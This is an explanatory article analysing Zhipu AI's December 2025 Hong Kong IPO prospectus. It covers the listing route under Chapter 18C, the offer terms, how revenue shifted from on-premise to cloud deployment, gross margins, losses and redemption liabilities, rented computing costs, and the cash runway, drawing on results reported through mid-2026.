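# Zhipu AI's Hong Kong IPO prospectus of December 2025

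## The company, the documents and the share sale

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and operate other software. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Firms MiniMax, Zhipu Clear Hong Kong IPO Hearings* reports that a team from Tsinghua University founded the company in June 2019 to commercialise research from the university's computer science department. Its models are called GLM. In 2022 it released GLM-130B, its first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), for anyone to download. By September 2025 it had released GLM-4.6. Companies, public bodies and software developers pay Zhipu to use its models and to have them installed and adapted.

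Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the company's lawyers in the sale, call it the first stock market listing of a large-model developer anywhere. Chinese developers outside technology groups such as Alibaba and Baidu had previously published little about their finances. Companies listing in Hong Kong must disclose several years of accounts, their main shareholders and the risks they see, so Zhipu's documents of December 2025 gave the first audited view of the business. The documents use the company's registered name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported in June 2026 that the company planned to change its English name to Z.AI, and in July it became Z.AI Co., Ltd.

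### From first filing to prospectus

Zhipu originally meant to list on the mainland. In April 2025 it registered with the Beijing securities regulator for "tutoring", a compulsory stage in which an investment bank prepares a company for its application. The Star's *China AI unicorn Zhipu eyes IPO filing this year after DeepSeek’s success* (2025) named the bank as China International Capital Corporation (CICC) and gave October as the target for finishing preparations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) cited people who said that by 11 July Zhipu was considering listing in Hong Kong instead, where the sale might raise about US$300 million. Zhipu later revived the mainland plan as an additional share issue, in the same announcement as its change of name.

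A company applying to list in Hong Kong writes its listing document in stages. It first submits a draft, called the application proof, to the exchange, whose staff question the company and its sponsor (the bank that vouches for the application). After the exchange's listing committee has heard the case, the company publishes a near-final draft, called the post-hearing pack. It publishes the prospectus when the terms of the share sale are ready.

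Zhipu reportedly filed its first application on 30 June 2025, and the filing appears to have been confidential. No public version of that draft has surfaced, and eleven days later Bloomberg's sources still described Hong Kong as an option under discussion. Other Chinese AI companies filed confidentially at about this time. Zhipu's Shanghai rival MiniMax did so in June, according to Yicai Global, and Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin did so in January 2026, according to RTHK. If the June date is right, Zhipu's first draft cannot have contained accounts for the half-year that ended the same day, so the company must have added them before the hearing.

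The hearing took place on 16 December. The post-hearing pack appeared three days later, along with an announcement in which Knowledge Atlas Technology named the five banks coordinating the sale, led by CICC. The announcement also warned that the exchange might still reject the application and that investors should rely only on a registered prospectus. The pack covers the business and the accounts in detail but omits anything that would amount to an offer. "[REDACTED]" replaces the price, the number of shares, the expected proceeds and even the number of months the company expected its cash to last.

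The prospectus of 30 December filled these gaps. The company registered it with Hong Kong's Registrar of Companies and opened the public offer the same morning, with applications to close on 5 January. The prospectus also set a single price, whereas the draft had allowed for a range.

### Why Zhipu needed Chapter 18C

Under Rule 8.05 of the exchange's listing rules, a company must ordinarily pass one of three financial tests, and Zhipu could pass none of them. The first test is based on past profits, and Zhipu had made a loss in every year it reported. The other two require revenue of at least HK$500 million in the latest financial year and a minimum market value, and one of them also requires positive cash flow. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was RMB312.4 million, which is well below HK$500 million after conversion.

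The exchange admits such companies under Chapter 18C, in force since 2023. The chapter covers "specialist technology" businesses, and Zhipu qualified under artificial intelligence, which the rules class as next-generation information technology. Since there are no profits on which to base a valuation, the chapter relies on the judgement of professional investors and on insiders keeping their shares. The results of both appear in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *發售價及配發結果公告* (2026), the 7 January announcement of the final price and allotment.

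At least half of the shares on offer had to go to investors independent of the company, so that outsiders would in effect set the price. Experienced independent investors also had to own at least 10% of the company at listing. Two earlier investors, the venture capital firm Legend Capital and the delivery company Meituan, met this condition by themselves, with a combined 10.07%.

The founders, the staff shareholding vehicles and key researchers may not sell their shares until January 2027, twelve months after the listing. Chapter 18C of the exchange's listing rules required a lock-up of only six months for Legend and Meituan, but mainland Chinese law bars all pre-listing shareholders from selling for twelve, so both companies must wait the full year. The front of the prospectus also carries a warning, specific to Chapter 18C companies, that they are difficult to value and that investors risk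 paying an inflated price.

### Audited figures and other claims

The accountants' report is the strongest evidence in the prospectus. It covers 2022, 2023, 2024 and the first half of 2025, the "track record period", under international accounting standards. The figures for the first half of 2024 are unaudited and included only for comparison. The more than fourfold rise in half-year revenue from 2024 to 2025 therefore compares an audited figure with an unaudited one. The company's estimate that revenue grew by over 60% in the third quarter of 2025 comes from internal management accounts, which are also unaudited. The company calculates its adjusted losses from the accounts, but uses its own definition, which the accounting standards do not prescribe.

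The financial statements do not include counts of customers, devices or tokens (the fragments of text in which developers measure a model's use). The figures may well be accurate, but a total of 8,000 institutional customers, for example, does not show how many paid a significant sum.

The market rankings warrant more caution. They come from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, Zhipu's industry consultant for the listing, which ranks Zhipu as China's largest independent developer of general-purpose models in 2024 and the second largest overall, with 6.6% of the market by revenue. Frost & Sullivan puts the whole Chinese market at RMB5.3 billion, but Zhipu's revenue is only 5.9% of that. It is 6.6% of the RMB4.7 billion that comes from institutional customers, and the shares of the four rivals in the same table also fit this smaller total. The difference is small and doesn't change the order.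 The order is fragile, though, because Zhipu leads the third company by only about RMB10 million, and rounding could account for a good part of that.

The table calls the rivals Companies A to D. Their descriptions sometimes make them identifiable. Company B, founded in 1999 and listed in Hong Kong and New York, is almost certainly Alibaba. But readers cannot check the revenue that Frost & Sullivan assigns to these companies. Hong Kong listing documents may also leave customers and suppliers unnamed, giving only their share of sales or purchases. Names occasionally appear elsewhere. One buyer in the share sale was an arm of the machine-vision company Luster LightTech, and Knowledge Atlas Technology had to identify it as a customer because the rules require disclosure of such ties.

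The exchange, the Securities and Futures Commission and the Registrar of Companies all disclaim responsibility for the prospectus's contents, in standard wording that appears on every Hong Kong prospectus. Admission to trading means that the company has met the conditions for listing, but does not certify that its forecasts are sound or its market rankings correct.

### The offer

Zhipu offered 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each, for gross proceeds of HK$4,348.1 million. It expected to keep HK$4,173.4 million after estimated listing costs of HK$174.7 million. The sale raised the number of shares from 402,810,690 to 440,230,190, so buyers in the offer received 8.5% of the company. Baker McKenzie (2026), which advised the underwriters, calculated that the offer price valued the company at about HK$51 billion, or US$6.55 billion. That is about 150 times Zhipu's 2024 revenue.

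The company planned to spend 70% of the net proceeds, HK$2,921.4 million, on research into general-purpose models. That is less than a year's research spending at the rate of early 2025. It planned to spend 10%, or HK$417.3 million, on each of three other uses: the platform through which it delivers its models; business partnerships and strategic investments; and working capital and general purposes. All four categories are broad, and the research category could cover almost anything a model developer does.

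Before the public could apply, eleven cornerstone investors had agreed to buy 68.63% of the offer at the offer price and hold their shares for six months. The largest, JSC International Investment Fund, took 32.03%. JSC, Luster and one other cornerstone investor, which together bought 34% of the offer, were closely connected with existing shareholders, so the exchange had to waive one of its rules to let them take part.

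Mainland law locked up all the older shares and the cornerstone investors had locked up theirs, which left about 11.7 million shares, or 2.7% of the company, free to trade before any over-allotment. Knowledge Atlas Technology cautioned in its allotment announcement that, with ownership so concentrated, small trades could move the price a great deal.

The public part of the offer was initially 1,871,000 shares, or 5% of the total. Applicants asked for 1,159.46 times that number. Under the terms of the offer, demand above 50 times the initial amount triggered a transfer from the institutional part, which raised the public part to 20%, or 7,483,900 shares. Of 204,871 valid applications, 50,907 succeeded. One in twenty people who applied for the minimum of 100 shares received them. Each of the 291 applicants who asked for the maximum of 935,500 shares, at a cost of nearly HK$110 million, received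 1,300.

Such a multiple is a poor measure of how much investors wanted to own. At the offer price, the public applications add up to some HK$250 billion, about five times the value of the company, and anyone asking for the maximum could expect to receive a tiny fraction of it. Institutions, which had less reason to inflate their orders, asked for 15.28 times the shares first set aside for them. Wang (2026) reports in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut* that MiniMax, which listed a day later, also drew heavy public demand, with applications for 1,209 times its public shares.

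### The first day and the over-allotment

Zhipu's shares opened 3.27% above the offer price and then slipped briefly below it, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Reports of the closing price differ. *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (Lv, 2026) gives HK$130.60, a rise of 12.4%, while Cha's Bloomberg report, *China’s AI firm Zhipu climbs in debut, lagging hardware peers*, gives HK$131.50, a rise of 13.2%. The Bloomberg figure is better supported, because Wang reports the same price in *China Daily*, along with a market value of HK$57.89 billion, which matches that price multiplied by the number of shares.

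As Cha observed, this was a modest gain compared with those of the Chinese chipmakers that had listed in the preceding weeks. Investors at the time saw hardware as a safer investment, with clearer government support and less of the price-cutting that model developers faced. Cha also quoted an analyst, Douglas Kim, who valued Zhipu at HK$223 a share, based on 100 times sales. Across all of Zhipu's shares, that valuation implies annual sales of nearly HK$1 billion, close to three times those of 2024.

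CICC's purchases also supported the price on the first day. In a Hong Kong offering, the underwriters may sell up to 15% more shares than the offer contains. If the price then weakens, they can buy shares back in the market, which supports it. If the price holds up, they can instead require the company to issue the extra shares at the offer price. CICC bought 722,600 shares for between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20 each. Knowledge Atlas Technology dates the last of these purchases to 8 January, the first day of trading, so CICC made them all that day, around the time of the dip. By 2 February CICC had resold the shares for between HK$190.70 and HK$262.00 each, a range that includes Kim's valuation.

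On 4 February the underwriters exercised the over-allotment option in full, for 5,612,900 shares. This brought the company another HK$632.6 million after costs.

| | At listing | After the over-allotment |
|---|---|---|
| New shares | 37,419,500 | 43,032,400 |
| All shares | 440,230,190 | 445,843,090 |
| New shares as part of the company | 8.50% | 9.65% |
| Gross proceeds | HK$4.35 billion | HK$5.00 billion |
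| Net proceeds | HK$4.17 billion | HK$4.81 billion |
| Company's value at the offer price | HK$51.2 billion | HK$51.8 billion |

In July 2026 the company raised a further HK$31.41 billion by selling new shares, Linklaters reported.

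## Revenue from companies and public bodies

Most of Zhipu's revenue in the track record period came from on-premise deployment, which means installing models on customers' own computers. Less than a sixth of revenue came from cloud-based deployment, in which customers use models on remote servers.

| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premise deployment | 54.8 (95.5%) | 112.6 (90.4%) | 263.9 (84.5%) | 161.8 (84.8%) |
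| Cloud-based deployment | 2.6 (4.5%) | 11.9 (9.6%) | 48.5 (15.5%) | 29.1 (15.2%) |
| Total | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 |

For an on-premise customer, Zhipu's staff discuss the customer's data and intended uses, propose a model of suitable size, adapt it (for example by training it further on the customer's material) and install it. The price of the package depends on the models and computing resources it includes and on the cost of the work, and the customer pays once or annually. The arrangement suits organisations with sensitive data because the data can stay on their own machines.

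Cloud customers either subscribe for a fixed period or pay for the tokens they use. Their software typically sends requests to Zhipu's models through an application programming interface (API). Individuals mostly use Zhipu's website and apps for free, but some pay a subscription for extra features, and Zhipu counts that income as cloud revenue.

### When a sale becomes revenue

Zhipu records revenue from an on-premise sale once it has delivered the model and the customer has accepted it. It spreads revenue from a cloud subscription evenly over the contract and records usage charges as customers incur them. If a customer accepts an on-premise project in January instead of December, the whole sale moves into the next financial year.

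In 2024, only RMB44.9 million of Zhipu's RMB312.4 million in revenue came in the first half. Fast growth explains part of the imbalance, since a growing company sells more in the later months. But cloud revenue was growing too, and 37% of it came in the first half, compared with 10% of on-premise revenue.

Half-year growth rates are therefore a poor guide to the trend. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was 4.25 times that of a year earlier, but 29% lower than in the previous six months. Revenue for all of 2025 grew by 131.9%, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and second-half revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier.

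The table below adds later results, including those in Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Second-half figures are the full-year totals minus the first-half figures. Gross margin is the part of revenue left after subtracting the direct costs of serving customers, but not the costs of research, marketing and administration.

| | First half 2024 | Second half 2024 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
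|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-premise revenue (RMB million) | 26.8 | 237.1 | 161.8 | 372.2 | 128.7 |
| Cloud revenue (RMB million) | 18.1 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| Total revenue (RMB million) | 44.9 | 267.5 | 190.9 | 533.5 | 953.9 |
| On-premise gross margin | 62.6% | 66.4% | 59.1% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Cloud gross margin | 28.6% | -11.7% | -0.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

Cloud revenue, which depends less on the timing of acceptances, was 61% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier but slightly lower than in the second half of 2024. The prospectus shows the annual increase, but readers have to subtract one column from another to find the more recent fall.

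### Gross margins and the price of computing

On-premise work generated nearly all the gross profit in the track record period. Its gross margin was 53.6% in 2022, 68.2% in 2023, 66.0% in 2024 and 59.1% in the first half of 2025. The cloud margin fell from 76.1% in 2022 to 31.0% in 2023, 3.4% in 2024 and slightly below zero in the first half of 2025. The 2022 cloud margin means little because it is based on revenue of RMB2.6 million and direct costs of RMB0.6 million. Zhipu recorded no computing fees among its direct costs that year.

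Zhipu's fees to outside providers for the computing power behind its services were RMB12.0 million in 2023, RMB30.2 million in 2024 and RMB35.8 million in the first half of 2025. Zhipu must pay for the computing power used by every request to a cloud model, whereas on-premise customers run the model on their own machines. Zhipu does not divide the fees between the two businesses in its accounts. Some must have come from on-premise work, because the fees in the first half of 2025 exceeded the cloud business's total direct costs of RMB29.2 million.

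Zhipu was also earning very little for each token, which is the other half of the explanation alongside costs. Average daily use rose from 0.2 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 4.6 trillion in June 2025, a 23-fold increase, while cloud revenue was flat. This suggests that Zhipu was giving much of the service away or selling it very cheaply, though the token count does not separate paid from free use and so cannot give a true price. The price-cutting that worried investors when Zhipu listed was continuing in August 2026, when Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters that rivals including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot were lowering prices.

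Cloud revenue in the second half of 2025 was more than five times that of the first half, although daily use in November, at 4.2 trillion tokens, was slightly below the June level. Customers must have paid for more of their use, or paid higher prices. During the year Zhipu had introduced the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for developers who use its models to write software, and it reported more than 242,000 paying developers in its annual results. It attributed the improved cloud margin to lower costs of running the models, larger scale and price increases. In the prospectus, it had intended to attract customers with cheaper plans that limited access to the most demanding models. In February 2026 it raised the price of the Coding Plan by 30% and dropped the discount for new subscribers.

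### Few large customers and many small ones

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu had 95 institutional on-premise customers, which brought in an average of RMB1.7 million each. Its 3,061 institutional cloud customers brought in an average of less than RMB10,000 each. The headline figure of more than 8,000 institutional customers seems to be cumulative, since the total for the half-year was 3,156.

The five largest customers provided 55.4% of revenue in 2022, 61.5% in 2023, 45.5% in 2024 and 40.0% in the first half of 2025. The largest customer provided 15.4%, 14.7%, 19.0% and 11.0% in the same periods. In the first half of 2025, the top five paid about RMB76 million in total. If all five bought on-premise projects, which seems likely given the size of their payments, the other 90 on-premise customers paid an average of just under RMB1 million each.

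Zhipu was becoming less dependent on single customers. In 2025 as a whole, no customer provided more than 10% of revenue, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. But most of Zhipu's projects are one-off purchases, so it must keep finding new buyers, and its largest customers in one year are a poor guide to those in the next. Its contracts run for a year or less, so accounting rules don't require it to publish the value of work it has agreed to do but not yet delivered.

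The prospectus describes several uses by public bodies. Zhipu developed models that help cities monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times. Another system examines images and location data from roads and bridges to find structural hazards. For universities and researchers, Zhipu offers a platform that searches and summarises academic articles. The prospectus's examples from private business include smartphone assistants, financial market analysis, and software that checks factory video for safety risks.

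It is unknown how much public bodies pay, because the revenue tables divide sales by deployment method and, for on-premise work, by location, but not between government and private customers. Public bodies probably buy mainly on-premise, since Frost & Sullivan lists government and defence among the sectors that want control over their data. But banks, manufacturers and phone makers may buy the same kind of package, so the on-premise total isn't an estimate of government revenue. Separating government from private customers would also require deciding how to classify state-owned companies.

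Overseas sales began in 2024 and were small. In the first half of 2025, on-premise customers in Malaysia and Singapore provided RMB17.9 million and those elsewhere, including the United States, RMB0.9 million, together 9.8% of all revenue. These figures exclude cloud users abroad. In March 2026 Knowledge Atlas Technology said its business reached 218 countries and regions, but in the notes to its accounts it still attributed revenue substantially to customers in China and gave no breakdown by country.

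### Testing the market ranking

Zhipu's 6.6% share is of the institutional market, which Frost & Sullivan's industry chapter divides into RMB3.8 billion from on-premise deployment and RMB0.9 billion from the cloud. Zhipu's revenue is about 6.9% of the on-premise market and 5.4% of the cloud market. These shares are slightly too high because Zhipu's revenue includes some subscriptions by individuals, which the market totals exclude.

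The same chapter also gives figures for earlier years. The prospectus emphasises Zhipu's annual growth of over 130%, but the institutional market grew about twice as fast, by 261.3% a year between 2022 and 2024. Zhipu had entered this market early, and its share fell from roughly 15% in 2022, when the market was worth about RMB0.4 billion, to 6.2% in 2023. The fall is weak evidence of failure, because a large share of a tiny market is easy to lose, but it shows that Zhipu did not reach second place in 2024 by steadily gaining share.

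Besides Alibaba, two of the four anonymous rivals are identifiable from their listing details. Company C, which was founded in 2014, is headquartered and listed in Hong Kong and works mainly in computer vision, so it is SenseTime. Company D, founded in 2000 and listed in Hong Kong and on NASDAQ, is Baidu. Company A, the market leader, was founded in 1999 and is listed in Shenzhen. These details fit the speech-technology company iFlytek but aren't enough to confirm the match.

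All four rivals in the top five are listed companies, so they don't include ByteDance, which is privately owned and competes directly with Zhipu. Its absence may reflect low sales to institutions in 2024 or the way Frost & Sullivan defined the market, but readers can't tell which.

Frost & Sullivan expected on-premise deployment to make up 79% of the institutional market in 2026 and 76% in 2030. By the middle of 2026, however, Zhipu's own sales had shifted sharply towards cloud. The consultancy's forecast for cloud sales was probably too low, since Zhipu's cloud revenue for six months, at home and abroad, equalled more than a quarter of the RMB3.1 billion forecast for the whole Chinese institutional cloud market that year.

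### Contractor or platform

Critics of the valuation could find good evidence in the prospectus that Zhipu was a contractor, dependent on winning one project after another. Ninety-five on-premise customers provided most of its revenue. Staff costs were the largest direct cost of serving customers, at 54.4% of the total in 2024 and 39.4% in the first half of 2025. Zhipu also set money aside for warranties, as a builder or an equipment supplier would. If each new sale needs more engineers, revenue cannot grow much faster than the workforce, and such a company would rarely be worth 150 times its sales.

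The opposite view is that Zhipu was an early-stage platform business that sold projects because Chinese institutions were ready to buy them. The same models served every customer, so Zhipu did not have to build each product from scratch. An on-premise margin of about 60% is high for pure contract labour and suggests customers were paying for the model as well as the work. The number of institutional cloud customers nearly doubled, from 2,812 in 2023 to 5,457 in 2024. As of December 2025, however, those customers paid little, and the latest accounts showed no gross profit from them.

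Revenue for 2025 was RMB724.3 million, of which on-premise work provided RMB534.0 million, or 73.7%. This seemed at first to support the contractor view. Knowledge Atlas Technology also introduced a breakdown by product, saying that deployment method no longer covered its range of business. But the new "open platform and API" category is identical to cloud-based deployment, and the other three categories, for business agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), general-purpose models and technical services, add up exactly to on-premise revenue.

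In the first half of 2026, revenue rose to RMB953.9 million, more than in the whole of 2025. The open platform and API business provided RMB825.2 million of this, or 86.5%, while on-premise revenue fell by 20.5% from a year earlier. Comparing the first halves of 2025 and 2026 is fairer than comparing those of 2024 and 2025, because much of the 2026 revenue did not depend on when customers accepted a project.

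The contractor view accurately described the business in the track record period but was wrong as a forecast. At the end of June 2026 the company had 981 permanent staff, only 11% more than a year earlier, while revenue had grown fivefold. A business limited by its engineers' time could not have grown that fast with so few new staff. Supporters of the platform view were right about the direction, though they had little evidence for it in the audited accounts.

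Z.AI Co., Ltd. attributes the shift to better models, which can now complete whole programming tasks, and to its decision to scale back on-premise licensing in favour of higher-quality work. Some on-premise customers also moved to the API. On-premise margins fell from 59.1% to 37.9%, which fits poorly with the claim about quality. The company says they fell because it sold fewer licences for general-purpose models and more agents, which cost more to develop and deliver. Demand also grew elsewhere. Mo and Baptista report that MiniMax's revenue rose by 283% to US$116.6 million in the same half-year, against about US$142 million for Zhipu.

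The platform has so far been less profitable per yuan of sales. Zhipu's overall gross margin was 26.4% in the first half of 2026, down from 50.0% a year earlier. Gross profit still grew, from RMB95.4 million to RMB251.6 million, because sales grew so much. Z.AI Co., Ltd. emphasises that the cloud margin improved to 24.6%, from -0.4% a year earlier and 18.9% in 2025 as a whole. Compared with the second half of 2025, however, the cloud margin rose by only about two percentage points while cloud revenue grew fivefold, so economies of scale had not yet improved it much.

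This modest gain is hard to reconcile with two other figures in the interim results. Zhipu reported that its average API price had risen by about 101% since the start of 2026 and that the cost of producing each token had fallen by 80%. If both changes had applied to all its cloud business throughout the half-year, the cloud margin would have been above 90%. However, the price figure runs to the end of August, two months beyond the accounts, and the cost figure may cover only some models or chips. Coding Plan subscribers also pay on different terms from API customers. The audited and interim accounts are a safer basis for judging the business's economics than either percentage.

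It is also unclear how steady the new revenue will be. Zhipu describes it as recurring and predictable, but booked RMB854.3 million, or 90% of revenue, "at a point in time", the category it had associated with on-premise deliveries in the prospectus. On-premise sales were only RMB128.7 million, so at least 88% of cloud revenue must be in that category. Zhipu probably treats each paid request as a separate delivery, which would be consistent with billing by use. Most customers who pay this way have made no long commitment, though they may return every day.

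On Zhipu's balance sheet, payments received for services it had yet to provide doubled in six months to RMB302.3 million, a sign that more customers were paying in advance. Customers also owed RMB626.2 million on invoices less than three months old, nearly five times the on-premise revenue for the whole half-year. Most of that debt must therefore come from cloud customers buying on credit, who are more likely to be businesses with large accounts than individual developers. Such customers can bring in revenue quickly, but they can also compare prices and send their requests to another developer.

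Zhipu raised its prices when, by its own account, demand exceeded the available computing power. Those conditions may not last, and in August 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it rated above GLM-5.2 and sold at a tenth of the price.

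## Losses, research spending and computing costs

Zhipu's gross profit for 2024 was RMB175.9 million, less than an average month of its research and development spending. That spending totaled RMB2,195.4 million for the year, seven times revenue. Zhipu also spent RMB387.5 million on selling and marketing, which was more than its revenue, and RMB133.6 million on administration. It had other income of RMB19.3 million and set aside RMB17.0 million for debts it might not collect. Its operating loss was RMB2,538.4 million, and would still have been RMB343 million without any research and development spending.

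Zhipu's net loss was RMB2,958.0 million after financing and investment items. The largest of these by far was a RMB468.9 million charge for the rising value of redemption rights, which allowed early investors to make the company buy back their shares. Finance costs added RMB38.3 million to the loss. Gains on financial investments reduced it by RMB66.3 million, and Zhipu's share of the profits of associates (companies in which it holds a significant minority stake) reduced it by another RMB21.3 million.

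| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 31.4 | 80.5 | 175.9 | 95.4 |
| Research | -84.4 | -528.9 | -2,195.4 | -1,594.7 |
| Selling and marketing | -15.1 | -101.2 | -387.5 | -208.6 |
| Administration | -32.3 | -66.3 | -133.6 | -185.2 |
| Other operating items | 1.8 | -9.8 | 2.3 | -6.3 |
| **Operating loss** | -98.7 | -625.7 | -2,538.4 | -1,899.2 |
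| Redemption rights | -45.2 | -161.5 | -468.9 | -429.3 |
| Other financing and investment items | 0.3 | -0.8 | 49.2 | -29.3 |
| **Net loss** | -143.7 | -788.0 | -2,958.0 | -2,357.9 |
| Adjusted loss | -97.4 | -621.0 | -2,465.6 | -1,752.0 |

### Why investors' shares counted as a debt

Before the listing, investors had put more than RMB8.36 billion into Zhipu over eight rounds. Under international accounting standards, a company that could be forced to buy back its own shares for cash must record a liability. It records the liability at present value, which is the possible future payment discounted for the time until it is due. The liability grows as the payment date approaches, and each increase counts as a loss.

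In 2024 the debt rose by RMB3,497.1 million to RMB6,676.9 million. Roughly RMB3 billion of the increase was new investment, which brought in cash and did not affect the loss. The remaining RMB468.9 million was a change in the debt's value, which added to the loss without Zhipu paying any cash. In the second half of 2025 the debt grew by 5.3%, or about 11% a year, entirely because of the change in value.

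At the end of June 2025, Zhipu had assets of RMB5.10 billion and liabilities of RMB11.25 billion, leaving net liabilities of RMB6.15 billion. Investors' redemption rights accounted for RMB9.56 billion of the liabilities. Without them, Zhipu's assets would have exceeded its liabilities by RMB3.41 billion. Zhipu had only RMB2.55 billion in cash, so it could not have paid if many investors had demanded their money.

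The listing ended the investors' rights. A clause in their terms would have revived those rights if the listing had failed, so the obligation stayed on the balance sheet until trading began. It had reached RMB10.07 billion by the end of 2025 and became equity on 8 January 2026, with no payment to the investors. The conversion and the money from the share sale turned net liabilities of RMB8.11 billion at the end of 2025 into net assets of RMB4.43 billion six months later.

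### What the adjusted loss leaves out

Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2024 was RMB2,465.6 million, RMB492.4 million less than its net loss. Redemption rights account for 95% of the difference and share-based pay for the rest. Zhipu had no listing costs that year.

Leaving out the redemption charge is reasonable, since it used no cash and ended with the listing. Leaving out share-based pay is harder to justify because, although it also uses no cash, staff receive it in return for work and it reduces existing shareholders' stakes in the company. It rose from RMB23.6 million in 2024 to RMB558.3 million in 2025, which is partly why the adjusted loss grew by 29% in 2025 while the operating loss grew by 49%.

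### Research spending and rented computing power

According to press accounts of the prospectus, computing services made up more than 70% of Zhipu's research spending in the first half of 2025. Zhipu's staff costs support this. The *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* gives total staff costs of RMB499.6 million for that half-year, including share awards. Of this, RMB37.6 million went to staff who installed and maintained models for customers, which Zhipu counts as a direct cost of sales. If every other employee had worked in research, their pay would have been only 29% of research spending, so at least 71% must have gone on other things. The true share was higher because some of those employees worked in sales and administration.

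This check shows that Zhipu's research budget depended much more on the price of computing than on salaries, although it does not separate computing services from other research spending, such as data preparation and equipment depreciation. The balance has since shifted further towards computing. In the first half of 2026, the whole company's pay bill equalled only 23% of research spending.

Research spending rose 26-fold between 2022 and 2024. Zhipu attributed the increase to a larger research team and to buying far more outside computing services and hardware. Depreciation on property and equipment, which includes computing hardware, rose from RMB16.6 million in 2022 to RMB63.8 million in 2023 and RMB270.3 million in 2024.

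A company that buys machines pays upfront and spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Leasing specific machines has a similar effect, because the company generally records them as assets and the future rent as a debt. If it buys computing as a service, it records the fee as an expense when it uses the service.

Zhipu relied mainly on leased machines for its computing in 2024 and on computing services in 2025. As a result, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology, its capital expenditure fell by 84%, from RMB462.3 million to RMB74.7 million, even though its need for computing was growing quickly. Capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of how much Zhipu invests in its models. The switch may also have made research spending rise faster in 2025, since service fees are recorded as expenses sooner than the cost of leased machines.

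Renting computing capacity lets Zhipu expand without a large initial payment, and the supplier bears the risk that chips become outdated. Suppliers are also responsible for obtaining the chips, which helps Zhipu because it is under US export restrictions. However, renting exposes Zhipu to suppliers' prices and to shortages, and the company lists its reliance on outside computing among its main risks.

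In 2026 Zhipu reported running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, but it must still have been renting most of them. All its property and equipment had a book value of only RMB855.1 million in June, which is less than RMB9,000 per chip even if Zhipu owned nothing else. Of the total, RMB360 million came from the purchase of one company, Beijing Hongzuan, in May.

The five largest suppliers received 54.5% of Zhipu's purchases in 2022, 53.6% in 2023, 47.3% in 2024 and 50.2% in the first half of 2025. Over the same periods, the largest supplier's share fell from 33.1% to 16.4%, 15.6% and then 13.4%. These percentages cover all purchases, including marketing, so Zhipu may have depended more heavily on its leading computing suppliers than these figures show. Using several suppliers also offers little protection when the whole market is short of capacity, as Zhipu said it had been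 since February 2026.

On Zhipu's balance sheet, unpaid computing fees rose from RMB269.5 million at the end of 2024 to RMB727.3 million a year later and RMB1,427.4 million in June 2026. Its advance payments, mainly for computing, rose from RMB116.3 million to RMB1,243.7 million in six months, probably to reserve scarce capacity.

### How long the money would last

Zhipu estimated in the prospectus how long it could keep operating at its recent rate of spending. Its average monthly cash use was RMB3.0 million in 2022, RMB105.9 million in 2023, RMB194.5 million in 2024 and RMB327.3 million in the first half of 2025. These figures combine cash used in operations, equipment purchases, lease payments and net purchases of investment products. Including investment products somewhat distorts the measure, because the money in them still belongs to the company.

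At the end of October 2025, Zhipu had RMB8,943.1 million in cash, short-term investments and unused bank facilities. This would last about 27 months if the company used RMB327.3 million a month.

Most of that money was unused credit. At the end of December, Zhipu had RMB2,259.1 million in cash, RMB377.3 million in short-term investments and RMB5,235.9 million in unused credit facilities, so credit made up two-thirds of the total. The proportion was probably similar in October, since Zhipu issued no new shares in between. Without the credit, its December cash and short-term investments would have lasted only eight months at the same rate.

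The estimate also assumed that staff numbers, especially in research, would not rise significantly and that Zhipu would make no large capital investments. The permanent staff grew by 24% in the second half of 2025, though about half of that increase had been reversed by June 2026. Spending rose much more than staff numbers. In the first half of 2026, the Hong Kong share sale brought in about RMB4.3 billion after costs and bank loans rose by RMB1.5 billion, but cash, deposits and short-term investments together rose by less than RMB1.8 billion. About RMB4.1 billion must therefore have flowed out, or nearly RMB690 million a month.

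That is twice the rate in the prospectus, though it includes acquisitions and the advance payments for computing. At that rate, the RMB8,943.1 million would have lasted 13 months.

### Can growth outrun the cost of models?

In the prospectus, Zhipu argued that it would become profitable as its sales grew faster than its costs. It planned to reach more customers and industries, make research more efficient, limit administrative costs and focus its marketing on cloud services.

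Conventional software companies often follow this path because serving another customer costs them little. Zhipu's computing costs rise with use, and it must keep training new models to retain its customers, so it cannot easily stop research once a product is on sale. It released six main versions of GLM, from 4.6 to 5.3, in about eleven months.

Results since the listing allow a test. The second-half figures below are the 2025 totals minus those for the first half.

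| RMB million | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs of sales | 95.5 | 332.2 | 702.3 |
| Gross profit | 95.4 | 201.2 | 251.6 |
| Research | 1,594.7 | 1,585.8 | 2,131.2 |
| Selling and administration | 393.7 | 502.5 | 281.0 |
| Operating loss | 1,899.2 | 1,887.5 | 2,146.6 |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,360.3 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752.0 | 1,430.0 | 1,964.1 |
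| Research per yuan of revenue | RMB8.35 | RMB2.97 | RMB2.23 |

Zhipu's net loss rose by 59.5% to RMB4.72 billion in 2025, after the company had warned in its prospectus that the loss would grow significantly. Research was a major expense at about RMB3.18 billion, which was coincidentally about the same as the adjusted loss.

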